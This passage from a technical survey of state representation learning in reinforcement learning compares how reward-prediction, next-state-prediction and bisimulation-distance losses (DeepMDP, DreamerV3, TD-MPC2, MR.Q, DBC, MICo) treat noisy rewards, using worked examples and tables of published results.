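| With probability ½ | 1, then 1 from A | 1, then −1 from B |
| With probability ½ | −1, then −1 from B | −1, then 1 from A |
| Return without discounting | 2 or −2 | 0 for certain |
| Return at γ = 0.9 | 1.9 or −1.9 | 0.1 or −0.1 |
| Expected return | 0 | 0 |

States c and d have the same reward distribution and the same probability of reaching each class, so they are bisimilar under the 2009 definition. But the return varies much more from c than from d. At γ = 0.9, the CVaR at level 0.5 is −1.9 from c and −0.1 from d. The variance of the return is the variance of the reward, plus the variance of the discounted next value, plus twice their covariance. This is 1 + 0.81 + 1.8 = 3.61 for c and 1 + 0.81 − 1.8 = 0.01 for d. Separate distribution matching ignores the covariance, so it does not preserve even the variance of the return, which Castro and colleagues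 gave as their reason for using it.

As with reward sequences, matching the joint distribution of the reward and the next state's class solves the problem. The Bellman equation for return distributions in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) shows why. The return from a state has the same distribution as R + γG(X′), where the reward R and next state X′ come from a single random transition, and G(X′) is a random return from X′. We can repeat the induction from the previous section with distributions in place of values, starting with a return of 0 everywhere. If all members of each class have the same return distribution after n rounds, then the distribution of R + γG(X′) depends only on the joint distribution of R and the class of X′, so states that agree on this joint distribution also agree after n + 1 rounds. The argument requires the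 policy to act the same way in all members of a class.

Kastner and colleagues draw the reward and the next state separately in their definition of a process, so c and d cannot occur in this form in their setting. For agents that see their costs in the worst-case setting, *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) compares the sets of possible pairs of cost and next representation. For c, the pairs are (1, A) and (−1, B), and for d they are (1, B) and (−1, A). These sets differ, although c and d have the same possible costs and the same possible next states.

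### Rewards as evidence about a hidden state

An agent that only cares about its expected return can still lose something when the state is hidden, because a reward may be informative. Suppose a prize of 10 is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. The agent first has to ring a bell, which works only once, and sees nothing when it does so. It then opens one door, and the problem ends. Earlier observations have told the agent which of three kinds of bell it has:

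- After history g, the bell pays 1 if the prize is on the left and −1 if it is on the right.
- After history h, the bell always pays 0.
- After history k, the bell pays 1 or −1 according to a fair coin that has nothing to do with the doors.

The mean reward for ringing is 0 in all three cases. If the agent cannot use its rewards, it has to guess a door each time, and ringing is worth 5γ. If it remembers its rewards, it knows after g where the prize is, and ringing is worth 10γ. After h or k it still has to guess.

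| History | Mean reward | Reward distribution | Value at γ = 0.9, rewards not seen | Value at γ = 0.9, rewards remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 1 or −1 | 4.5 | 9 |
| h | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| k | 0 | 1 or −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Expectation matching appears to fail here because it treats histories g, h and k as having the same reward, although g is worth twice as much as the other two. Matching reward distributions would not fix this, because it would allow g and k to merge although their values differ, and would separate h from k although their values are equal.

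The theorem still holds because Subramanian and colleagues leave past rewards out of the history. For an agent that cannot see its rewards, all three histories have value 4.5, and merging them is correct. Ni and colleagues make the same assumption, but note in a footnote that a history should in general include past rewards.

If the agent sees its rewards, the solution is to include them in the history, treating each reward as part of the next observation. The proof does not change and the reward condition (RP) still compares only means, but the next-representation condition (ZP) now separates g from h. Ringing the bell after g adds either 1 or −1 to the history. The expected reward for opening the left door is 10 if the history contains 1 and 0 if it contains −1, so RP requires different representations for the two histories. After h, the expected reward for opening the left door is 5, which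 requires a third representation. Ringing the bell therefore leads to different next representations from g and from h, so ZP requires the encoder to keep g and h separate. After k, the expected reward for either door is 5 whichever reward the agent sees, so the encoder can give the resulting histories the same representation as those after h and correctly merge h with k.

Whether an agent should use its rewards in this way depends partly on the problem. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that rewards can help identify the hidden state and that the standard belief update wastes this information. They added rewards to the update and found that this improved speed and solution quality on several standard problems.

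Predictive state representations describe a hidden state by the probabilities of future observations, and some versions count rewards among these observations. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) raises the objection that rewards are something designers construct to rank behaviours, not a feature of the environment. There can also be practical reasons to leave rewards out. A robot trained in a simulator may get a reward computed from information that it will not have after training, and a policy that relies on observing this reward would then stop working. A trader whose rewards are profits does not have this problem, and ignoring the profits would waste information.

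### Noisy rewards need more samples

An agent that learns r̄ from experience estimates it by averaging sampled rewards, and the typical error of an average of n samples shrinks as 1/√n. In state s, one visit gives r̄ exactly. In state t, the reward has standard deviation 1, so it takes about 100 visits to reduce the typical error to 0.1 and 10,000 to reduce it to 0.01.

Neural networks can suffer much more than this suggests. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise with mean 0 to the rewards of Atari games. This leaves r̄ unchanged, and hence the optimal values and policies. They trained a standard algorithm, A2C, in which one network picks actions and another estimates values. They compared it with two variants. The first also had to predict the reward, as an auxiliary task. The second learned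 a separate estimate of the expected reward and used this estimate, instead of the observed reward, to train the value network. These are the average scores in the game Breakout, over three runs:

| Standard deviation of the noise | A2C | A2C with reward prediction as an auxiliary task | A2C with estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | 275 | 271 |
| 0.1 | 223 | 223 | 257 |
| 0.2 | 114 | 119 | 239 |
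| 0.3 | 28 | 30 | 222 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 11 | 210 |

Random play scores 1.7, so ordinary A2C learned almost nothing at the highest noise level, even though the noise does not change the best policy. Predicting the reward as an auxiliary task hardly helped, but training on the estimated mean recovered most of the score. The benefit varied between games. In Space Invaders, at the highest noise level, training on estimated rewards scored 474 and A2C scored 218. In Pong, all three methods were about as bad as random play.

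Results on four simulated robots were similar, with ten runs each. Without noise, scores with estimated rewards were 8% worse on average than those of the better of the two baselines. They were 29% better with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 176% better at 0.4. When the noise instead randomly replaced rewards with 0, estimated rewards clearly helped only if at least 90% of rewards were replaced.

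Romoff and colleagues explain the gains with the variance formula from the example with c and d. Averaging removes the variance of the reward from the training target, which always helps if the reward and the next value are not negatively correlated. In d they are negatively correlated, so replacing the reward by its mean of 0 leaves only the discounted next value in the target and raises the target's variance from 0.01 to 0.81. In c, the same replacement reduces the variance from 3.61 to 0.81. An estimate that also depends on the next state would avoid the problem in d, because there the next state determines the reward.

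These experiments are evidence that noise makes learning harder, but they don't show that an encoder should keep noisy and quiet states apart. Doing so can slow learning. Suppose the agent visits each of the 1,000 states from the earlier example ten times, where every state has mean reward 1 but the spreads c now differ between 0 and 1. Expectation matching merges the states, so the agent can average the rewards from all 10,000 visits, with a typical error of at most 0.01. Under distribution matching, it has to estimate each state's mean from that state's ten visits, and the typical error for the noisiest states is about 0.3.

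Merging s and t discards useful information about which samples are reliable. If an agent visits each state 50 times and keeps them separate, its estimate of the mean reward is exact for s and has a typical error of 0.14 for t. If it merges them and averages all 100 rewards, the typical error is 0.07 for both, which is better for t but worse for s. An agent that knew the means were equal and s had no noise could use only the rewards from s and make no error in either state.

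## Reward and next-state prediction as auxiliary losses, since 2019

RP and ZP require that φ(s) and the action determine the expected reward and the distribution of the next representation. The obvious way to train such an encoder is to attach two networks that predict these quantities and penalise their errors. Whether this matches reward distributions or only expected rewards depends on how the loss compares a prediction with a sampled reward.

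### The DeepMDP losses

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, gave this approach its theory. Next to the encoder φ they train a reward network R̂ and a transition network P̂, with two losses:

reward loss = |R(s,a) − R̂(φ(s),a)|

transition loss = W(distribution of φ(s′), P̂(·|φ(s),a))

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, with the distance between representations as its ground metric. The gradients of both losses pass through the prediction networks into the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep the information needed to predict rewards and next states.

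Suppose the two losses are at most L_R and L_P for every state and action, and the model's value function for a policy changes by at most K per unit of distance between representations. Then the model's values for that policy are within (L_R + γK·L_P)/(1−γ) of the true ones. The later bound by Subramanian and colleagues has the same form. Gelada and colleagues also prove a version for average losses, which is closer to how neural networks learn. If L_R and L_P are averages over the states and actions the policy visits, the same formula bounds the average error over those visits. The values can still be badly wrong in states the policy rarely enters.

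If the reward and next-state prediction losses are both 0 everywhere and the model is smooth enough, the bisimulation distance between two states is at most a constant times the distance between their representations. States that share a representation are therefore bisimilar. Bisimilar states need not share a representation, because an encoder that copies the state unchanged can also bring both losses to 0. The prediction losses only penalise merging states that are not bisimilar, whereas losses on the distance between pairs of states can pull bisimilar states together.

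The Wasserstein distance is hard to minimise from samples, so Gelada and colleagues assume deterministic transitions in their experiments. The transition loss is then the distance between the predicted and the actual next representation. They tried this on DonutWorld, a small environment in which an agent earns rewards for running clockwise around a ring. The encoder had to compress a 32 × 32 image into two numbers, and it recovered the agent's position on the ring. When there were four identical rings and the agent was placed on one at random, the encoder gave matching positions on all four rings almost the same representation.

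### What a squared-error loss learns

*DeepMDP* writes the reward as a fixed number R(s,a). If rewards are random, the agent only has samples r, and a common choice is the squared error (f − r)², where f is the network's prediction. Write f − r as (f − r̄) + (r̄ − r), where r̄ is the mean reward r̄(s,a). When we square this and take the mean over r, the cross term vanishes because r̄ − r has mean 0. So

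E[(f − r)² | s,a] = (f − r̄(s,a))² + Var(r | s,a).

The variance does not depend on the prediction or the encoder, so it adds a constant to the loss, and the loss falls only as f gets closer to r̄(s,a). An encoder can therefore reach the lowest possible loss exactly when a network can compute r̄ from its output for every action, which is RP. Minimizing squared error matches expected rewards even when that is not an explicit goal.

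In the running example, s always gives reward 1 and t gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the encoder merges them and the network predicts 1, the squared error is 0 in s and 1 in t, or 0.5 on average. Keeping the states apart doesn't lower the loss, because the best prediction for each is still 1. Merging s with a state that always gives 0 would raise the average loss from 0 to 0.25, because the best shared prediction is 0.5.

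With little data, though, a large network can memorise individual rewards, and then it fits the noise after all.

If a network is trained to predict the whole reward distribution, the gradient pushes the encoder to separate s, where the reward is always 1, from t, where it is 0 or 2 with equal probability, although this distinction has no effect on expected returns. Suppose the network outputs a probability for each possible reward, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the reward that occurred. If the encoder merges s and t, and the agent visits them equally often, the best prediction is 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the average loss is 1.04. If the encoder separates them, the loss is 0 in s and ln 2 in t, or 0.35 on average. With 1,000 states that have mean reward 1 but different spreads, the encoder would have to store the spread of each one.

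### Clipped and log-scaled rewards

Scores in Atari games differ by orders of magnitude, so many agents clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 or compress rewards with a logarithm. Multiplying all rewards by a constant c is harmless, because it also multiplies the mean by c. Clipping and logarithms are not linear, so with them the argument above applies to the mean of the transformed reward, not the mean of the raw reward.

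A sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise both have mean 1. Clipping rewards at 1 lowers the gamble's mean to 0.1. On the scale ln(1 + r), the sure reward becomes 0.69 and the gamble averages 0.1 × ln 11 = 0.24, which maps back to e^0.24 − 1 = 0.27.

The choice of error measure can have a similar effect. A model trained with the absolute error on sampled rewards learns to predict the median, which is 0 for the gamble. For t in the running example, every prediction from 0 to 2 minimizes the expected absolute error. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear beyond that, the model learns to predict 0.11 for the gamble.

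| Reward loss | Prediction for a sure 1 | Prediction for 10 at probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 |
| Huber loss | 1 | 0.11 |
| Squared error after clipping to [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.1 |
| Squared error on ln(1 + r), mapped back | 1 | 0.27 |

A transformed loss can let the encoder merge states with different values, which is more serious than wasting some capacity by separating states with the same value. On the log scale, the gamble looks the same as a sure reward of 0.27, though its expected reward is almost four times as large. After clipping, it looks the same as a sure reward of 0.1, and a sure reward of 1 looks the same as a sure reward of 10.

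If a value loss on raw rewards also trains the encoder, it can still separate states that reward clipping makes indistinguishable. If the value loss uses clipped rewards too, the agent is solving a different problem. It prefers a sure reward of 1 to a 0.1 probability of 20, although the gamble's expected reward is 2.

### Reward losses in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q

DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent, learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. Summaries tend to describe its reward loss in terms of logarithms. Murphy mentions "symlog encodings" for the reward, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists "symlog-based prediction targets" among the features that make the agent stable. The function symlog(x) is ln(1 + x) for x ≥ 0 and −ln(1 − x) for x < 0, and symexp is its inverse. Squared error on symlog rewards would give a prediction of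 0.27 for the gamble.

The formulas in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, use a cross-entropy loss for rewards. One passage says that the reward predictor uses squared error on symlog values, but the section on robust predictions uses a different loss for rewards and returns because they may be random. The reward network outputs probabilities for a row of bins, whose positions are spaced exponentially from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about ±485 million. The training target is a "two-hot" vector, which splits a weight of 1 between the two bins nearest to the observed reward so that the weighted average of their positions equals the reward. The loss is the cross-entropy between this vector and the predicted probabilities. The agent predicts the reward by averaging the bin positions, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

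Training with cross-entropy recovers the mean reward. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the average target vector. The bin values, weighted by a target vector, average to the observed reward, so weighting them by the average target vector gives the mean reward. The logarithm affects only the positions of the bins.

Suppose the bins are at symexp(0), symexp(1), symexp(2) and symexp(3), which are 0, 1.72, 6.39 and 19.09. A reward of 10 puts a weight of 0.72 on 6.39 and 0.28 on 19.09. If the reward is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the average target puts 0.9 on 0, 0.072 on 6.39 and 0.028 on 19.09. The mean of this target is 1, which is the expected reward.

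TD-MPC2, which plans robot movements in a learned model, predicts rewards slightly differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but simplifies the reward loss for this family of agents to a plain squared error. According to *TD-MPC2* (2023), the agent treats reward prediction as classification "in a log-transformed space", with soft targets and cross-entropy. The released code averages the bins in log space and applies symexp to the result. For the gamble this gives 0.27 again, so a planner that adds up predicted rewards would undervalue it. This hardly matters on the simulated robots usually used for testing, because their rewards are nearly deterministic.

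The third agent, MR.Q, uses a learned model only to train its encoder and never plans with it. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from a theory that uses squared error. One of their theorems requires only RP and ZP, and therefore only expectation matching. Their algorithm nevertheless predicts rewards with a two-hot cross-entropy loss over exponentially spaced bins, because they found it better at predicting sparse rewards and less sensitive to reward size. Replacing this loss with squared error made little difference on simulated robots but lowered the average Atari score by 0.79, where 1 is the gap between random play and a human player.

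MR.Q trains its value network on the observed rewards, so a bias in the predicted reward cannot reach the values directly. The reward loss affects the values only through the encoder, and the two-hot loss shapes the encoder differently from squared error. With the two-hot loss, the encoder has to allow prediction of each state's average target vector, and two states with the same mean can have different vectors. With the four bins above, s has weights of 0.42 on 0 and 0.58 on 1.72, while t has 0.50 on 0, 0.47 on 1.72 and 0.03 on 6.39. Both vectors give a mean of 1, but the loss is lower if the encoder separates the two states.

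The size of this reduction depends on the bins. Here it is 0.015, because most of the rewards in the example fall between the same two bins, where the loss captures only their mean. With bins at 0, 1 and 2, it is 0.69, the same as for a network that models the whole distribution. Finer bins bring this loss closer to distribution matching, even when the agent's reward prediction is the exact mean. The extra pressure to distinguish reward distributions probably matters less in DreamerV3, because its encoder must also reconstruct the observations and so keeps most distinctions anyway.

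### Leaving out the reward loss

An agent that also learns values may not need a reward loss. Ni and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if an encoder φ satisfies ZP, and some function Q of the representation equals the optimal value function, with Q(φ(h),a) = Q∗(h,a) for every history h and action a, then φ also satisfies RP.

The proof constructs the reward from the values. Define

R_z(z,a) = Q(z,a) − γ E[max Q(z′,a′) | z,a],

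where the maximum is over a′. This is a function of z and a alone, because by ZP they determine the distribution of z′. For any history h, rearranging the Bellman equation gives

E[r | h,a] = Q∗(h,a) − γ E[max Q∗(h′,a′) | h,a].

By assumption, Q∗(h,a) = Q(φ(h),a) and Q∗(h′,a′) = Q(z′,a′), where z′ = φ(h′). By ZP, the mean of max Q(z′,a′) is the same given h and a as given φ(h) and a. The right-hand side therefore equals R_z(φ(h),a), so the expected reward is a function of φ(h) and a, which is RP.

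In the trader example, each B town has value 3.27. Moving on from a B town leads to an A town, worth 4, or a B town with equal probability. The recovered reward for moving on is 3.27 − 0.9 × (2 + 1.64) = 0, which is correct.

Two states with the same Q∗ can still need different representations under ZP. State q₁ pays 0.1 and leads to s, while s pays 1 and leads to u. The two states q₁ and s have the same Q∗ but different expected rewards. Since s and u have different values, an encoder that supports Q∗ must give them different representations. The next representations after q₁ and s therefore differ, so ZP forces the encoder to separate q₁ from s.

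This subtraction recovers only the mean reward, since Q∗ contains no other information about the reward. An agent trained with a value loss and next-representation prediction is therefore trained to match expected rewards, even without a reward loss. If the values come from clipped rewards, however, the subtraction gives the mean of the clipped rewards. Some value losses also depend on the full reward distribution. C51, the Atari agent to which Gelada and colleagues added their losses, learns the distribution of the return, so its value loss separates s from t.

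No agent has the exact Q∗ while it is still learning. The same subtraction works for the value function of any policy that chooses its actions from z. This is closer to what an agent has during training, but the function must still be exact. Ni and colleagues also show that if the values are off by at most α and the next-representation distribution by at most δ, the recovered reward is off by at most (1+γ)α + γρδ, where ρ again measures how sharply the value varies with z. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and α = 0.5, the first term is already 0.95. An error of 5% of the largest possible value therefore leaves the reward almost unconstrained, because rewards are small differences between large values.

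The theorem supports a simple algorithm that adds a single loss, the squared error in predicting the next representation, to any standard value-learning method. In an earlier ablation on several Atari games, Gelada and colleagues found that C51 did as well with only the transition loss added as with both the transition and reward losses. With only the reward loss added, performance collapsed in one game, Seaquest.

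### Constant encoders and the stop-gradient

A constant encoder satisfies ZP, and although RP normally rules it out, training can still get stuck there.

Gelada and colleagues trained an Atari encoder only on the reward and transition losses. The value network learned from the encoder's output but sent no gradients back to it. The representations collapsed to 0 for every state, and larger batches, meant to include more varied rewards, did not solve the problem. The agent did as well as one with a fixed random encoder only after they added a loss for reconstructing the image. In DonutWorld the representations also shrank towards 0 early in training, but the encoder recovered after a few thousand steps.

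One reason is that the encoder can lower the transition loss by shrinking its representations, without making reward prediction worse. If it divides every representation by 100, the squared transition error falls by a factor of 10,000, and the reward network can compensate by multiplying its weights by 100. Another reason is that rewards in many games are rare, so a network that always predicts 0 is nearly right.

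Squared error explains a further part of the problem. For a given history and action, the expected loss for predicting the next representation splits in the same way as the reward loss:

E‖g − φ(h′)‖² = ‖g − E[φ(h′)]‖² + variance of φ(h′),

where g is the predicted representation. For rewards, the variance was a constant that the encoder could not change. Here the encoder produces the target, so it can lower the loss by making φ(h′) less variable, which means discarding whatever is hard to predict. Removing the variance term from the loss would require two independent next observations from the same history and action, and an agent usually gets only one.

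Most current methods use a stop-gradient, which treats the target φ(h′) as a constant when computing gradients, so the loss changes the encoder only through the prediction. The target can come from a copy of the current encoder (a "detached" target), from a slowly moving average of past encoders, or from a copy that the agent updates at intervals. Ni and colleagues call a target without a stop-gradient "online".

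A small linear example shows the effect. Suppose there is one action, the representation is a single number z = w·s, and the model predicts its next value z′ as θz. The loss is half the mean of e², where e = θz − z′ is the prediction error. Training updates w by gradient descent in small steps.

- With an online target, w changes at the rate −E[e(θs − s′)]. Its dot product with w is −E[e(θz − z′)] = −E[e²]. So w gets shorter for as long as there is any error, and stops only when z is perfectly predictable or w is 0.
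- With a stop-gradient, w changes at the rate −θE[es], and the dot product with w is −θE[ez]. If θ is the best choice for the current w, then E[ez] = 0, because that is the condition for the loss to be lowest in θ. So w keeps its length.

Theorem 3 of Ni and colleagues extends the second result to representations with several dimensions, to several actions and to short histories. The encoder's weight vectors keep their initial lengths and the initial angles between them, so dimensions that start out distinct cannot merge. The theorem assumes a linear encoder, infinitely small training steps, no value loss, and a transition model that is always optimal. Ni and colleagues also show that a stop-gradient allows training to settle where the prediction equals the mean next representation, which is EZP. An online target does not guarantee this in random environments.

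The stop-gradient changes the path of training, but the constant encoder still has the lowest possible loss. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) makes this point about image encoders trained in the same way.

Trained networks match the theory only in part. On four simulated robots, Ni and colleagues measured how many of the representation's 50 dimensions were in use. The number stayed much higher with a stop-gradient than with online targets, and returns were higher too. In a set of grid worlds, however, only the moving average preserved the dimensions. The detached copy lost some of them, although the theorem applies equally to both. Fujimoto and colleagues report that MR.Q did worse on all four of their benchmarks when they replaced its target encoder with the current one.

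With a target encoder, a model can learn a usable representation without predicting rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) reports that MR.Q's return was 10,455 without its reward loss and 10,492 with it. Without any encoder losses, the return was 2,987. MR.Q does not train its encoder on values, so Theorem 2 cannot explain this result. The run without the reward loss still had a small loss for predicting the end of an episode, and the task gives an informative reward at every step, so the result may not carry over to problems with rare rewards.

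Other agents have protection built into the loss. DreamerV3 measures the mismatch between the predicted and actual next representation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and ignores it below a threshold, so making the representation more predictable beyond that point does not reduce the loss. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes a variant, NE-Dreamer, that predicts an embedding of the next observation. Its loss rescales each dimension to the same variance within a batch, then rewards correlation between the prediction and the target in the same dimension and penalises it between different dimensions. A constant encoder gets a high loss because its output has no variation to correlate.

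### Which methods use which conditions

Ni and colleagues classify earlier methods by the conditions their encoders would satisfy if training succeeded. The following table lists the main ones and adds later agents, with DreamerV3 listed separately. MuZero and EfficientZero learn a model of a game and search it for good moves. SPR adds multi-step prediction of the next representation to an Atari agent, and *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) adapts it to agents that learn from each observation as it arrives. LSFM is the successor-feature method of Lehnert and Littman, and TD-MPC is the predecessor of TD-MPC2. DBC and *MICo* also train on distances between pairs of states.

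| Method | Value loss trains encoder | Predicts reward | Predicts next representation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP (2019) | yes | yes | yes | online |
| MuZero (2020) | yes | yes | no | none |
| SPR (2020) | yes | no | yes | moving average |
| LSFM (2020) | yes | yes | mean only | detached |
| DBC (2020) | yes | yes | yes | detached |
| *MICo* (2021) | yes | no | no | none |
| EfficientZero (2021) | yes | yes | yes | detached |
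| Subramanian and colleagues (2022) | no | yes | yes, or next observation | detached |
| TD-MPC (2022) | yes | yes | yes | moving average |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | no | yes | yes, and current observation | stop-gradient on either side, in two separate losses |
| TD-MPC2 (2023) | yes | yes | yes | detached |
| Ni and colleagues (2024) | yes | no | yes | detached or moving average |
| MR.Q (2025) | no | yes | yes | copy updated at intervals |
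| *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) | yes | no | yes | moving average |
| *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) | yes | no | yes, and next observation | target network |

In the methods that predict the next representation but not the reward, the encoder has to learn about rewards from the value loss, as in Theorem 2. The last one in the table also predicts the next image, so its encoder keeps details that are irrelevant to both rewards and values. In the methods whose encoders get no gradient from the value loss, the encoder learns about rewards from the reward loss, and the form of that loss determines which states the encoder may merge.

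A "yes" under next-representation prediction often overstates what a method achieves. Ni and colleagues point out that squared error and cosine distance, which is squared error on vectors of length 1, aim only at the mean of the next representation. Matching the mean is the same as ZP when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, it gives only EZP, which does not preserve values in general.

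## Distance losses computed from sampled rewards, since 2020

Some losses train the distances between representations directly, whereas prediction losses affect them only indirectly. Given two states s and t, a distance loss pushes the distance between their representations φ(s) and φ(t) towards the bisimulation distance between s and t. Two camera images of the same situation with different backgrounds should then get nearly the same representation. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) compares a family of such methods experimentally.

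Most of these losses use the on-policy metric, whose reward gap is the difference between the average rewards r^π of two states. These averages are unknown, and the agent's memory holds one sampled reward per past transition, so the usual solution is to compare two sampled rewards.

### DBC and MICo

Amy Zhang, Rowan McAllister and colleagues published Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) in 2020. For a pair of stored transitions, one from s with reward r₁ and one from t with reward r₂, its loss is

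( ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂_s, P̂_t) )².

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences over the dimensions, and P̂_s and P̂_t are the distributions of the next representation that a learned model predicts. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that squares the distances moved and takes the square root of their average. DBC uses W₂ because the model predicts Gaussian distributions, for which it has a simple formula. If the dimensions are independent, W₂ is the square root of ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖², where μ and σ are the predicted means and standard deviations.

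Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that DBC departs from the theory by using W₂, measuring distances differently in the first and last terms, and using a learned model. The proof that a unique bisimulation metric exists does not cover these changes. Chen and Pan (2022), in *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a unique metric is still guaranteed only if both the model and the policy are deterministic.

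*MICo*, whose name stands for "matching under independent couplings", avoids the Wasserstein distance altogether. It draws the two next states s′ and t′ independently and averages their distance:

U(s,t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ E[U(s′,t′)].

Independent draws are one way to pair samples from the two distributions, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest expected distance over all such pairings. U is therefore at least as large as the on-policy metric, so it also bounds the difference between V^π(s) and V^π(t). The equation for U is also the Bellman equation of a process whose states are pairs of the original states and whose reward is the reward gap. Standard methods for learning values from samples can therefore learn U without a model of the transitions.

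In training, the target for a pair of transitions is |r₁ − r₂| plus γ times the current estimate of U(s′,t′). Castro, Kastner and colleagues, who developed the method, added the *MICo* loss to five Atari agents, and each agent's combined score over 60 games improved. On 12 simulated robot tasks with image inputs, the best agent they tested was SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with the *MICo* loss added. Replacing DBC's distance loss with *MICo*'s brought DBC only up to the level of plain SAC.

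### A state and its copy

Both losses compare the sampled rewards r₁ and r₂ before averaging. Over many pairs, the reward term averages to E|r₁ − r₂|, whereas the metric uses |E[r₁] − E[r₂]|.

In the running example, state t gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. If one reward is sampled from each of two copies of t, the rewards are equal half the time and differ by 2 otherwise, so the average absolute difference is 1. The difference in mean rewards and the Wasserstein distance are both 0, because the two reward distributions are identical. Sampling more pairs does not help, because the average converges to 1. To reach 0, the loss would have to average each copy's rewards before taking the absolute difference.

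The error can build up over time, as the excess in the Wasserstein gap did. If t led back to itself instead of to u, the distance between its two copies would be 10 at γ = 0.9, as large as the value of either copy.

Chen and Pan prove that the sampled loss for *MICo* still has a unique fixed point, and that its distances are never below the true *MICo* distances. The value bound therefore still holds but is looser. They add that DBC has the same problem.

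The extra distance loosens the bound and also affects the encoder. Suppose two images both show state t and differ only in their background. If the encoder gives them the same representation, their distance is 0 while the target is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If it places them 1 apart, the squared error is always 1. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by storing the background, which a bisimulation loss is supposed to remove.

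For squared differences, the size of the error follows from a simple identity. Write each reward as its mean plus noise. When the two samples are independent, the cross terms average to 0, which leaves

E(r₁ − r₂)² = (E[r₁] − E[r₂])² + Var(r₁) + Var(r₂).

For the two copies of t, this gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the squared difference is 0 or 4, with mean 2. For s and t, it gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

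The variance has two sources: noise in the reward for a given action and the policy's choice between actions. Chen and Pan assume that r is fixed for each state and action, so their variance comes only from the policy. The policy is also the main source on simulated robots, where rewards are nearly deterministic. In state m, which gives 0 for left and 2 for right, choosing at random produces the same reward samples as t, so m is also 1 away from its own copy.

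*MICo* proves that learning from sampled transitions converges to U when rewards depend only on the state, and suggests comparing state-action pairs when they do not. Comparing pairs would remove the variance due to the policy, but it would not help with t, where the reward is still random after the agent has chosen its action.

### Self-distances

In *MICo*, the distance between a state and itself can be non-zero even when the rewards are exact, because two independent draws of the next state can differ. For example, suppose state x gives a reward of 1 and then stays at x or moves to y with equal probability, while y gives 0 forever. At γ = 0.9, the distance U(x,y) is 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82, which equals the difference in value. But U(x,x) is about 1.06, because two copies of x can move to different states.

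An ordinary distance between vectors cannot reproduce this, since it is always 0 from a point to itself. *MICo* therefore defines the distance between two representations as

½(‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(y)‖²) + β × (the angle between φ(x) and φ(y)),

with β = 0.1. The distance from a state to itself is then the squared length of its representation. Two images of t can have identical representations of length 1, which gives the required distance of 1 without pushing them apart.

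What separates different states is then the angle. Its part of the distance approximates the reduced distance, which subtracts half of each self-distance:

ΠU(x,y) = U(x,y) − ½U(x,x) − ½U(y,y).

The reduced distance is 0 between a state and its copy, but it is no longer an upper bound on the difference in values. In the example, it is 1.82 − 0.53 = 1.29, while the difference in values is 1.82. In small randomly generated processes, the reduced distance was on average above the difference in values, and closer to it than U or the on-policy metric were.

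*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* proves that the reduced distance is a squared distance between points in a Euclidean space with at most as many dimensions as there are states. Fewer dimensions are enough if some error in the distances is acceptable. For example, 222 dimensions are enough for 1,000 distinguishable states if each distance can be off by up to 50%.

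The paper also gives a value bound with a correction term, |V^π(x) − V^π(y)| ≤ ΠU(x,y) + √2σ/(1−γ), where σ² is the largest variance of the next state's average reward. The bound is false as stated, because next states can have the same average reward but different values. Suppose a state leads to one of two others with equal probability, and all three give reward 0. After that, one branch gives reward 1 at every step and the other gives 0. Then σ = 0. At γ = 0.9, the starting state has value 4.05 and the zero-reward branch has value 0, but the reduced distance between them is only 2.03. Adding half of each state's self-distance to the reduced distance always gives a valid bound, because the sum is U.

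These results assume that the reward gap is the difference of means. With sampled rewards, the subtraction does something else. What remains of the reward gap is

E|r₁ − r₂| − ½E|r₁ − r₁′| − ½E|r₂ − r₂′|,

where r₁′ and r₂′ are further independent samples from the same two states. *A Kernel Perspective* calls this quantity the energy distance, though it applies it to next states and not to rewards. For distributions of real numbers, it is 0 only if the two distributions are equal. So *MICo*'s practical loss leads to distribution matching, although its definition uses means.

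For s and t, the remaining gap is 1 − 0 − ½ = ½. For any two of the 1,000 states with rewards 1 − c or 1 + c, the gap is half the difference in c, so the loss separates these states even though they all have the same value. The loss also fails to separate t from m, as does any comparison that pools the policy's actions.

### Subtracting the variance

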